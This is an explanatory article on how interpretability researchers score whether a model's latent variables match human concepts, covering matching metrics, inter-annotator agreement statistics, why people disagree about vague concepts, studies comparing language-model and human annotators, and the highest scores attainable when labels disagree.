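# Vague Concepts, Annotator Disagreement and the Limits of Concept-Matching Scores

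## What does it mean for a latent variable to match a human concept?

Concept matching is a way of testing what the numbers inside a trained machine-learning model stand for. A model computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a video of a street, into an output, such as a steering command. Some of these numbers may track things that people have words for, like a wheel, a striped belly, or a pedestrian who is about to cross. To find out, a researcher reads the value of one number on many inputs and compares the values with what people say about the same inputs. A matching score measures how well the two agree. Concept matching is part of interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain models by looking inside them.

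A concept-matching score depends on the people who label the examples as well as on the model. When people disagree about whether a concept applies, no latent variable in any model can match all of their labels, and even the best possible score may be less than perfect. The size of the gap depends on how the score is calculated and on the labels.

### Latents, and why an auditor cares about them

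A latent variable, or latent, is a number that a learned model computes and that may or may not stand for something people have a word for. For example, *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a network that compresses each observation of a simulated world from 180 numbers into 8 latents. Nobody assigns meanings to these latents, so anything they stand for is learned during training.

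In larger networks, single neurons often make poor latents. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of driving models, attributes this to neurons that each encode several unrelated features. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations with a few active latents out of many. If $x$ is a list of $d$ activations, the autoencoder learns a dictionary $D$ of $m > d$ directions and an encoder that produces a list $z$ of $m$ latents, such that $x \approx Dz$ and most entries of $z$ are zero. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ has one meaning.

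*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used latents from a self-driving system's path planner to correct the planner's choices. The correction cut the planner's position error over five seconds by 3.44%, compared with 2.86% for an encoder of the same size without the autoencoder's pretraining. The latents therefore carry useful information, but the lower error doesn't show whether any of them matches a human concept.

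Suppose an auditor finds a latent in a driving model that tends to be high when a pedestrian is about to cross. If the latent stands for that concept, she can check whether the car slows when it rises, or use it after a crash to check whether the model had detected the danger. But if the latent instead tracks "person near painted stripes", both checks fail on a road without a crossing, and she may not notice.

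Her concept is also harder to define than it looks. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the driving dataset PIE separates the intention to cross from the act of crossing. A few more seconds of video show whether someone crossed, but people have to judge whether that person intended to, and their judgments differ. *PSI* (2021), which presents a dataset with several annotators for each of more than 300 pedestrians, found that annotators disagreed about both a pedestrian's intention and when it changed.

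### The steps of a test

The procedure goes back at least to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which defined a network's interpretability as how closely it aligns with concepts that people understand. Most later tests take the same approach.

1. The researcher chooses the items (images, texts or scenes) and a list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues merged several image collections into one with 1,197 concept labels. A latent that stands for something missing from the list will score badly however clean it is.
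2. Annotators say, for each item, whether the concept applies. Where several people answer, the researcher often takes the share who said yes and rounds it at one half, so that an item with 55% of the votes and an item with all of them end up with the same label.
3. The researcher runs the model on every item and records the latent's value.
4. She either keeps the raw value or picks a threshold above which the latent counts as "firing". Zhou and colleagues set it so that each latent fired on the top 0.5% of image locations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, count any value above zero.
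5. She computes a score for each pair of latent and concept, and usually reports the best latent for each concept.

The best of many thousand latents can score well by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same search. They also let a group of latents stand for one concept, since an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Their group fires when any member does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead requires every member to fire. Both studies report F1, but scores under the two rules are not directly comparable.

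### The matching scores

Ten invented clips can show how the common scores work. For each clip, one annotator has said whether a pedestrian is about to cross, and the latent has a value between 0 and 1.

| Clip | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Latent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

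With a threshold of 0.4, the latent fires on A, B, C, E and F. Three of these are labeled yes, so they are true positives (TP), and the other two are labeled no, so they are false positives (FP). D is a false negative (FN) because it is labeled yes but the latent doesn't fire on it. The remaining four are true negatives (TN), which are labeled no and don't make the latent fire.

| Score | In words | Formula | Here |
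|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all clips on which latent and label agree | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 0.70 |
| Precision | of the clips where the latent fires, the share with a yes label | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 |
| Recall | of the clips with a yes label, the share where the latent fires | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
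| Intersection over union (IoU) | clips that are positive on both counts, divided by clips that are positive on at least one | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 |

IoU is most natural within an image, where the items are pixels and the latent has a value at each location. If an annotator outlines 60 pixels as "pedestrian", the latent fires on 50, and the two regions share 40, the IoU is 40/70, or 0.57. Zhou and colleagues summed these overlaps over the whole collection and called a latent a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. F1 and IoU always rank latents in the same order, since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

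Other scores can do without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the latent is higher on a random yes clip than on a random no clip, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the yes clip higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{\text{yes}} \times n_{\text{no}}}$$

The ten clips make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one yes clip and one no clip. The yes clip has the higher value in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

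Pearson's correlation measures how closely the latent's raw value $x$ and the label $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) rise and fall together in a straight line. With a bar for the average over all clips and $s$ for the standard deviation,

$$r = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{s_x\, s_y}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and comes to 0.55 here.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the label. With $a$ for whether the latent fires and $b$ for the label,

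$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

For the clips, the mutual information between the latent and the label is 0.12 bits, out of the 0.97 bits that would remove all uncertainty about the label. Mutual information doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a latent that fires exactly when nobody is about to cross gets the maximum score.

The same latent and labels have now produced scores from 0.12 to 0.83, so a score of 0.7 means little unless the metric is named. The choice of metric matters most for rare concepts. If 10 clips in 1,000 show someone about to cross, a latent that never fires has an accuracy of 0.99. AUROC can also be misleadingly high. If a latent ranks 40 "no" clips above all ten "yes" clips and the other 950 "no" clips below them, its AUROC is 0.96, but if an alarm's threshold were low enough to catch every pedestrian about to cross,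 four out of five alarms would be false.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) addressed this worry with two checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one, they randomly deleted half of a concept's yes labels, and in the other, they randomly added yes labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should drop in both cases. Accuracy dropped for only about 24% of real neurons after the deletions and 70% after the additions, while F1 dropped for 94% and nearly 100%, respectively. AUROC, with the latent as the detector, dropped for about 53% after the deletions. F1, IoU and correlation passed both checks. But the checks assume the original labels are correct, so passing them does not show how a score behaves when those labels are in doubt.

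Oikarinen and colleagues mostly treat the latent as the ground truth and the concept as the prediction, so what they call "recall" is precision in the table above, and vice versa.

None of these scores shows that a latent encodes the concept. Klotz and colleagues stress that a latent can follow a concept because of background cues or things that tend to occur together. They therefore add a second test, using pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, to check whether the matched latents change in the right direction.

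### Agreement between annotators

A matching score compares a latent with labels from human annotators. Researchers use agreement statistics, which compare the annotators' labels with one another, to judge whether those labels are fit to serve as a standard.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Its weakness is that some agreement comes about by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement to be expected if each annotator handed out yes and no at random, at his or her own usual rate,

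$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One of them uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Their 70% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

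The gap becomes extreme when a concept is rare. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of finding mentions of gene renaming in a text of 19,000 words, where about 200 words qualify. If two annotators each marked 200 words with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text. The invented counts below, for two annotators labeling 1,000 clips, keep agreement at 98% while the concept becomes rarer.

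| Both yes | Only first says yes | Only second says yes | Both no | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 970 | 98% | 96.1% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 98% | 98.0% | −0.01 |

In the bottom row the annotators never once pick the same clip. An auditor who saw only the 98% would think the labels excellent.

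Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from all annotators' pooled answers. It works for any number of annotators and allows missing answers, so it suits large labelling jobs where each person sees only some of the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on 6 of 10 yes-or-no items. Their 20 answers contain 14 noes and 6 yeses, and two answers drawn at random from these 20 differ 44% of the time. The observers differ on 40% of the items, so alpha is only 0.095.

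By a common convention, which Artstein thinks reasonable, agreement coefficients above 0.8 count as reliable. He also warns that several different coefficients are called "kappa", so a paper should specify which one it reports. High agreement does not make labels true, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio remark.

### What a low score leaves open

Clip E above has a latent value of 0.7 and the label "no". This mismatch lowers the latent's precision by the same amount whatever its cause. The latent may be at fault because it responds to anyone standing near the kerb. The label may be wrong because the annotator missed a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Or the pedestrian may have one foot off the kerb and her eyes on her phone, and careful people who see all of this still give different answers. In that case the problem is that the concept "about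 to cross" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

Low agreement among annotators suggests a problem with the labels or the concept. But *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can reflect real differences of view as well as ambiguity, difficulty or error, and that the agreement figure alone does little to distinguish these causes.

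What counts as a fault also depends on which of three possible targets the latent is supposed to match. The first is a crisp label, a single yes or no for each item, regardless of who or what decided it. The second is the label distribution, the share of a stated population of annotators who would give each answer. The third is an idealized concept, what "about to cross" would mean without error, missing information or loose wording.

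## Why do careful people disagree about whether a concept applies?

Two annotators watch the same clip of a pedestrian at a kerb and disagree about whether she is about to cross. This can happen in at least five ways, and the remedies differ.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline case | The pedestrian slows at the kerb and half turns toward the road. Both annotators see this and still differ. | Only a ruling that draws a sharper line than the words do |
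| Ambiguous wording | One annotator takes "about to" to mean within a second. The other takes it to mean before the car arrives. | A clearer guideline |
| Different personal concepts | One annotator thinks that a person about to cross must have made up her mind. The other thinks it enough that she is moving toward the road. | A guideline that picks one concept and overrules the other |
| Missing information | A parked van hides the pedestrian's legs. | A longer clip or a second camera |
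| Slip of attention | An annotator on her four-hundredth clip presses the wrong key. | More care, or a second look |

Ambiguous wording is easy to mistake for a difference in concepts. Annotators who disagree because the wording is ambiguous would both admit, if asked, that the question had two readings, whereas annotators with different concepts each believe that it had only one and that the other person got it wrong.

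Better guidelines, more footage and more care can resolve much of this disagreement, but they don't eliminate borderline cases. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) gives the example of height. If John is of middling height, there may be no way to decide whether he is tall, even after measuring him to the millimetre. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have a hidden answer. A guideline could define "tall" as over 1.80 metres. Annotators with a tape measure would then agree, but they would be applying the guideline's concept, which only partly overlaps with the ordinary one. Most concepts have no such measurement. If the guideline defines "about to cross" as "her weight has shifted toward the road", it replaces a vague phrase with a less vague one, and some clips will be borderline for the new phrase too.

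### Asking people the same question twice

The classic evidence that ordinary concepts have borderline cases comes from *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978). Thirty Princeton students looked at 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and judged whether the item belonged to the category. They repeated the task in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

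The students agreed that typical members, such as a chair, were furniture and that unrelated items, such as a cucumber, were not. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another, and many also changed their own answers between sessions. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, give the gap between sessions as four weeks and the average consistency as 88%. That average includes all the easy items, so consistency on the hard ones was lower.

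Inattention is a poor explanation for this pattern, because distracted students should misjudge chairs about as often as bookends. Other categories have borderline cases too. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes another study in which people narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and narrowly rejected sponges as kitchen utensils and tomatoes as vegetables.

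Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, went back to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and compared each item's typicality with the share of yes answers it received. The items, 482 of them in 17 categories, lie close to a single S-shaped curve. Hampton's later paper explains the curve with a threshold model. A person compares the item with a prototype, which is a mental summary of the category, and says yes if the similarity is high enough. With $s$ for the similarity, $\theta$ for the average threshold and $\sigma$ for how much judgments scatter,

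$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. An item exactly at the threshold gets 50% yes answers. An item one $\sigma$ above it gets 84%, and an item two $\sigma$ above it gets 98%. The curve has no kink at which the clear cases stop and the borderline cases begin.

Some items did not fit the curve because their share of yes answers was out of line with their typicality. Many of these were words that people didn't know well, and the mismatch distinguishes a lack of information from a borderline case. Others were animals such as whales and bats, which look like members of one category but technically belong to another.

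### Do people waver, or do they differ?

A 65 to 35 split could arise in two ways. Everyone might hesitate and answer yes 65% of the time, or 65% of people might consistently answer yes and the rest consistently answer no. The threshold model fits both, since $\sigma$ can describe scatter within one person or between people.

Hampton, Dubois and Yeh ran a similar experiment at the University of Chicago, and their figures allow a rough check. Sixty students sorted 24 items in each of eight categories and repeated the task three to four weeks later. For items in the middle of the typicality range, around 35% of answers went against the majority, so two students would disagree on such an item roughly $1 - 0.65^2 - 0.35^2 \approx 45\%$ of the time. If every answer had been an independent toss of the same weighted coin, students would have changed their own answers at the retest just as often.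 They changed them only about 18% of the time. By this estimate, wavering accounts for about two fifths of the disagreement and lasting differences between people account for the rest.

The estimate is crude. The students may have remembered some of their earlier answers, although they were told to judge afresh. A lasting difference between two people also needn't mean that they have different concepts. They may share the same idea of furniture but disagree about how closely an object must fit it to count.

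*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2023) provides more direct evidence that concepts themselves differ. The study found measurably different versions of the concepts behind common nouns, including the names of familiar animals, and found that people overestimate how many others share their version. If people are unaware that their concepts differ, they won't ask the person who wrote the guideline which version to use.

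A confident answer also doesn't show that an item is clear, so an annotator who never ticks "unsure" may still be labeling borderline cases. In another experiment by Hampton and colleagues, 40 students could place an item fully in the category, fully outside it, or in one of seven boxes for partial membership. Even for items in the middle of the typicality range, where the answer was most contested, they used the partial boxes only 25 to 30% of the time.

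### Cups and bowls

In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers, some cup-like, some bowl-like and some in between, and asked them to name each one. *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning* (Jurafsky and Matsumoto, 2017) reproduces the definition of "cup" that he drew from their answers. Unusually for a definition, it includes a probability.

Write the ratio of a container's width to its depth as $1 \pm r$, so that $r = 0$ for a container exactly as deep as it is wide. Up to some value $r_b$, people simply call the thing a cup. Beyond a larger value $r_t$, they don't. In between, they use the word variably:

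$$P(\text{cup}) = \frac{r_t - r}{r_t - r_b}$$

The value $r_b$ is a sum of contributions from the container's other features. A single handle, a saucer, a tapering shape and use for drinking hot liquid each add to it. Each feature lets a container be wider or narrower and still count as a cup without disagreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r_b$ is 0.4 and $r_t$ is 1.2. A container with $r = 0.8$ then has an even chance of being called a "cup". If a saucer adds 0.2 to $r_b$, the chance rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The viewer knows the container's shape, material and use, but the answer still varies, because more information changes the probability without bringing it to 0 or 1.

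Labov also found that the answer depends on what is in the container. If people imagine food in it, more of them call the same drawing a bowl.

### How context moves the boundary

For some words, context is part of the meaning. Hampton points out that a big ant is smaller than a small elephant, and a tall five-year-old is shorter than a short adult. Anyone who applies "big" or "tall" needs a comparison class, the group of things the item is judged against. If a guideline doesn't specify the class, annotators supply their own. A car that is slow for a motorway would be fast in a car park, so two annotators who picture different roads will label the same speed differently without really disagreeing.

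Purpose might work in the same way. Someone furnishing a living room may leave the television out of the furniture, while someone planning the electrical sockets may want it on the list. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued from cases like this that much of the apparent vagueness of everyday categories arises because experimenters fail to give a context. Without one, they argued, each participant picks a sharp concept, and these concepts differ. If they were right, an auditor could remove most disagreement by adding a sentence to the guideline about what the labels are for.

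Hampton and colleagues tested this with 60 students. Twenty sorted the items with no context, 20 read a technical purpose for each category, such as tax rules for furniture, and 20 read a practical one, such as a mail-order catalogue for fruit. The table shows the share of answers that went against the majority, averaged over all items.

| Instructions | Answers against the majority | Same answer on retest |
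|---|---|---|
| No context | 18.6% | about 90% |
| Practical purpose | 17.1% | 91% |
| Technical purpose | 18.0% | 89% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a five-percentage-point drop in disagreement. The students might have skimmed the stories, so the researchers asked 40 new students to explain the purpose aloud and spend a minute thinking about how they would decide. Disagreement stayed at 17% under the practical purpose. It rose to 21% under the technical purpose, possibly because students who thought harder about the rules came up with different rules.

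One combination did behave as Braisby and Franks would expect. When students sorted tools for a department store's stock list, answers against the majority fell from 21% to 17% and consistency rose from 87% to 90%. Hampton and colleagues attributed this to the familiar setting, because students could picture the store's aisles and ask themselves where a thing would be. This was only one category out of eight, but it suggests that describing a concrete scene in guidelines may help where stating an abstract purpose doesn't.

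Purpose may still affect how people apply a concept, despite these results. Hampton and colleagues also describe an unpublished study by Braisby and Franks of borderline eggs, such as an Easter egg, which looks like an egg, and a scrambled egg, which has the substance of one. People who took a sculptor's point of view gave more weight to looks than people who took a biologist's. A context can change which items people accept as examples of a concept without making them agree more.

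What an annotator has seen recently also affects her judgment. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Similarly, an annotator who works through hundreds of clips in which hardly anyone crosses may start to say yes to pedestrians she would have said no to at the start. If two annotators with the same initial boundary see the clips in different orders, their boundaries may drift apart.

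### What a hidden context costs a latent

An invented example shows how much this can matter for a matching score. Suppose items are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how far a pedestrian leans toward the road. In one context, annotators say yes to everything above 0.3. In another, equally common context, they say yes only above 0.7. Within each context, they agree perfectly.

A researcher pools the labels without recording the context, and then tests a latent that gives each item's position on the scale exactly. She picks a fixed threshold $t$ between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first context the latent fails to fire on the items between 0.3 and $t$, which all have a yes label. In the second it fires on the items between $t$ and 0.7, which all have a no label. The average error is

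$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t - 0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - t) = 0.2$$

The threshold cancels out, so the accuracy is 80% wherever she sets it in that range and lower outside it. With $t = 0.2$, for example, the latent errs on 10% of items in one context and 50% in the other, so its accuracy is 70%.

A more complicated rule wouldn't do better if it still used only an item's position. Two fifths of the items lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and each of these gets a yes half the time, so any such rule will be wrong on them half the time. A rule that also uses the context can set the cutoff at 0.3 in one context and 0.7 in the other, and it reaches 100% accuracy.

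More generally, if the boundary moves by a distance $d$ and the rarer context makes up a share $w$ of the items, the best accuracy possible without knowing the context is $1 - wd$. With $w = 0.1$ and the same boundaries, that is 96%, so even a large shift in the boundary lowers accuracy only slightly if the context that causes it is rare.

The score in this example is 80% because the researcher discarded the context of each item. The annotators never disagreed about an item in its context, so the missing 20 points don't reflect a fault in the latent or vagueness in the concept. The researcher could recover them by recording the context.

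Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, measured a gain of this kind on real judgments, though these were about how similar pictures are, not whether a concept applies. The data came from people who saw one picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned these choices into a harder test for a model. Given three of the surrounding pictures, with the central one as context, the model had to predict which of those three pictures people would leave out.

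One set of three pictures shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. On its own, the set has two reasonable answers. People could leave out the dog because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles, or the canoe because the other two pictures both contain an animal. When the central picture was a deer, people left out the canoe.

Most vision models represent each picture by a fixed list of numbers, so the similarity between two pictures is always the same. Born and colleagues let it vary. If $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the lists for two pictures, they computed

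$$s_{ij\mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $A_c$ is a table of weights that a small network works out from the context picture $c$. With a deer as context, the weights raise the similarity of pictures with animals in them and lower the similarity of vehicles. The model then leaves out whichever picture doesn't belong to the most similar pair. Compared with a version that lacked $A_c$ but was otherwise trained on the same task, this improved accuracy by up to 15%. All six vision models in the study gained from it, including the three already tuned to match human similarity judgments. Part of what looked like noise in people's choices was therefore a regular response to the picture in the middle. The model leaves out what people had seen just before, which Born and colleagues name as a task for later work.

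### When people and language models stumble on the same texts

Disagreement has many sources, and it would be useful to tell from the labels alone which one is responsible. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that if very different annotators all disagree about the same items, the likely cause is ambiguity in the item or the instructions, rather than a failing of any one annotator.

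They took one yes-or-no concept, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, from each of 14 published political science studies, and drew 100 texts at random per study. They wrote a codebook (a set of labelling instructions) for each concept, based on the published article. Three groups then applied the same codebooks.

- The three authors, who are doctoral students with training in political science, labeled every text without discussing difficult cases. They had no practice on the individual tasks, so a drilled team might well have agreed more.
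- Thirteen large language models (systems trained on text that can follow written instructions) labeled every text. The oldest was Mistral 7B, from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.
- An online panel of 165 people in the United States labeled 20 texts each. For every study these were the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

Agreement among the three human coders varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Some of the low values reflect rare concepts. For example, the coders agreed on 90% of answers about whether diplomats were discussing commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37.

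The models agreed with the human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the coders' average fell to 0.28 and the models' alphas fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

To find out where the disagreements fell, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't, and checked how often the models matched the coder they had set aside. In the more reliable studies, the rate was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable studies, it was 0.81 and 0.65. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that split the human coders. Their disagreement was measured as $2p(1-p)$,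 where $p$ is the share of models that applied the concept, so it runs from 0 when they are unanimous to 0.5 when they split evenly. It rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the more reliable studies and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the others. Disagreement in the online panel was also 10 points higher on texts that had split the coders and 14 points higher on those that had most divided the models.

The codebooks may have been at fault, since they had been reconstructed from published articles. The analysis was therefore repeated on three further datasets with detailed instructions written by the original researchers or other specialists. The models were again more divided on the texts that split the three coders. Two of the datasets also allowed a comparison with the original coders instead, and there the difference was clear in one and just short of statistical significance in the other.

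The disagreements fall on the same texts, but this doesn't mean the texts are ambiguous. Suppose every text has one right answer. Seven in ten are easy, and each annotator, human or machine, gets these right 98% of the time. The other three in ten are hard, perhaps because they depend on background knowledge, and each annotator gets these right 70% of the time. All errors are independent. If two humans agree on a text, it is probably easy, and a model will match a third human 88% of the time. If the two humans split, the text is probably hard, and the model will match the third human 65% of the time. These invented numbers are close to the 0.89 and 0.66 that Nakamura and colleagues observed in the more reliable studies, even though no text in the example is ambiguous. Shared disagreement shows that some texts are harder for everybody, but not whether the difficulty comes from vagueness, wording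 or missing knowledge.

Two other parts of the study give more direct evidence on that question. For two of the topics, the researchers recruited five specialists with doctorates, who labeled the same 20 texts per topic as the online panel. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

| Group | Texts on which the models agreed most | Texts on which the models agreed least |
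|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The three coders | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Online panel | 60% | 66% |

The specialists split on the divisive texts as often as the doctoral students did. If those texts had been hard only because they required expert knowledge, the specialists should have agreed. This is weak evidence that the texts were ambiguous, since there were only two specialists for one topic and three for the other.

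The bottom row shows that in these two studies the panel disagreed slightly less on the divisive texts than on the easy ones, although across all 14 studies it disagreed more on the divisive texts. Its members agreed only 60% of the time on texts that nearly everyone else found easy. Vagueness can't explain that. Weaker attention or a poorer grasp of the instructions is more likely, and Nakamura and colleagues had expected online workers to be less attentive. A researcher who had only the panel's labels would see roughly the same level of disagreement on both kinds of text and couldn't tell disagreement caused by carelessness from disagreement caused by vagueness.

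The remaining evidence comes from an intervention, which makes it stronger in principle. The coders' alpha was 0.27 for one of the 14 concepts, whether an adviser's statement in a Cold War crisis concerned the adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. The coders and models then labeled the same texts again, and the coders' alpha rose to 0.64. Several newer models reached agreement of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the humans. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

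A good part of the disagreement about this concept came from the instructions. The human figure probably overstates the effect, since the coders had developed the new codebook themselves and were reading the texts for the second time. Familiarity can't explain why the models improved too. But the experiment covers only one concept, with an unusually bad starting point, so it doesn't show how much a better codebook would help with a concept on which people already agree fairly well. An alpha of 0.64 also means that plenty of disagreement remained under the new rules.

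Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. Annotators would agree more if a codebook told them to answer no whenever they were unsure, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that the labels might then be a worse measure of the concept. They suggest leaving the doubtful texts undecided instead. If 30 texts out of 100 are clearly about taxes, 50 clearly aren't and 20 could go either way, the researcher reports that between 30% and 50% of the texts are about taxes. To decide which texts are doubtful, she reads a random sample and asks, for each text, whether someone could reasonably defend the other answer. Disagreement among language models then helps her extend these judgments to the texts she hasn't read.

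An auditor testing a latent would do well to divide the work the same way. She can use disagreement among annotators, or among models, to find the clips that deserve a second look. She then has to watch each of those clips and ask the annotators for their reasons to find out whether it is borderline, badly described, half hidden or mislabeled.

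## How high can each matching score go when labels disagree?

Suppose an auditor has rewritten her guideline, found better footage and replaced careless annotators, but people still disagree about some scenes. The highest score a latent can get for matching their labels then depends on which scenes they disagree about, how evenly they split, and which metric she uses.

For each scene, let $p$ be the probability that an annotator drawn at random says yes. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, points out that such a probability depends on the population of annotators, the guideline, the context and the list of allowed answers. Once these are fixed, the values of $p$ determine the ceiling, which is the highest expected score that any latent could reach. A latent has only one value per scene, whichever annotator labels it.

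Every score uses the same 1,000 invented scenes and the same question, whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Each scene gets its label from one randomly chosen annotator.

| Scenes | $p$ | Expected yes labels | Expected no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | | 310 | 690 |

The calculations below take $p$ as known. A real auditor would have to estimate it, often from only a few labels per scene.

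### Accuracy

If a latent fires on a scene, it matches the label with probability $p$. If it doesn't fire, it matches with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is to take the larger of the two on every scene, so

$$\text{accuracy}^* = \text{average of } \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

For the 1,000 scenes, this is (600 + 200 + 70 + 60)/1,000, or 93%. A latent reaches this score by firing only on the scenes with $p = 0.7$ and $p = 1$. The same formula gives the 80% ceiling in the previous section's hidden-context example.

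The 93% ceiling is an expected value, so the ideal latent's score will vary with the set of labels. The number of matches has a standard deviation of about 6.7 scenes, so the ideal latent would score between 92.3% and 93.7% in roughly two labelings out of three. The best of many latents may therefore score above the ceiling by chance on one set of labels, but its score should drop on new labels.

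A high accuracy ceiling can also be nearly worthless. Inoshita estimated ceilings for GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that annotators labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". The estimated ceiling for grief is about 99.7%, but annotators chose grief only about 0.3% of the time, so a latent that never fires would score about as high. For "neutral", the ceiling is about 78%, and a latent that never fires would score about 74%.

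### F1

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of scenes on which the latent fires plus the number with a yes label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{\text{fired} + \text{labeled yes}}$$

Suppose the latent has an F1 of $F$, and the researcher lets it fire on one more scene. On average this adds $2p$ to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $2p > F$. The best latent therefore fires wherever $p$ exceeds half of the best attainable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

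| Latent fires on scenes with | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 200 | 0 | 110 | 0.784 |
| $p \ge 0.7$ | 270 | 30 | 40 | 0.885 |
| $p \ge 0.4$ | 310 | 90 | 0 | 0.873 |

The ceiling is about 0.885. Half of that is 0.44, so the latent should stay silent on the scenes with $p = 0.4$, though only just. The corresponding ceiling for IoU is 270/340, or 0.79. (These figures use expected counts. The average F1 over many labelings would differ very slightly.)

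Whether the latent should fire on a scene thus depends on which other scenes are in the set. If the auditor removes the 200 scenes in which a pedestrian is plainly about to cross, the F1 ceiling drops to 0.71. The firing threshold is half the ceiling, or 0.355, so the latent should now fire on the scenes with $p = 0.4$, even though those scenes haven't changed. A threshold tuned for F1 on one collection may be wrong for another.

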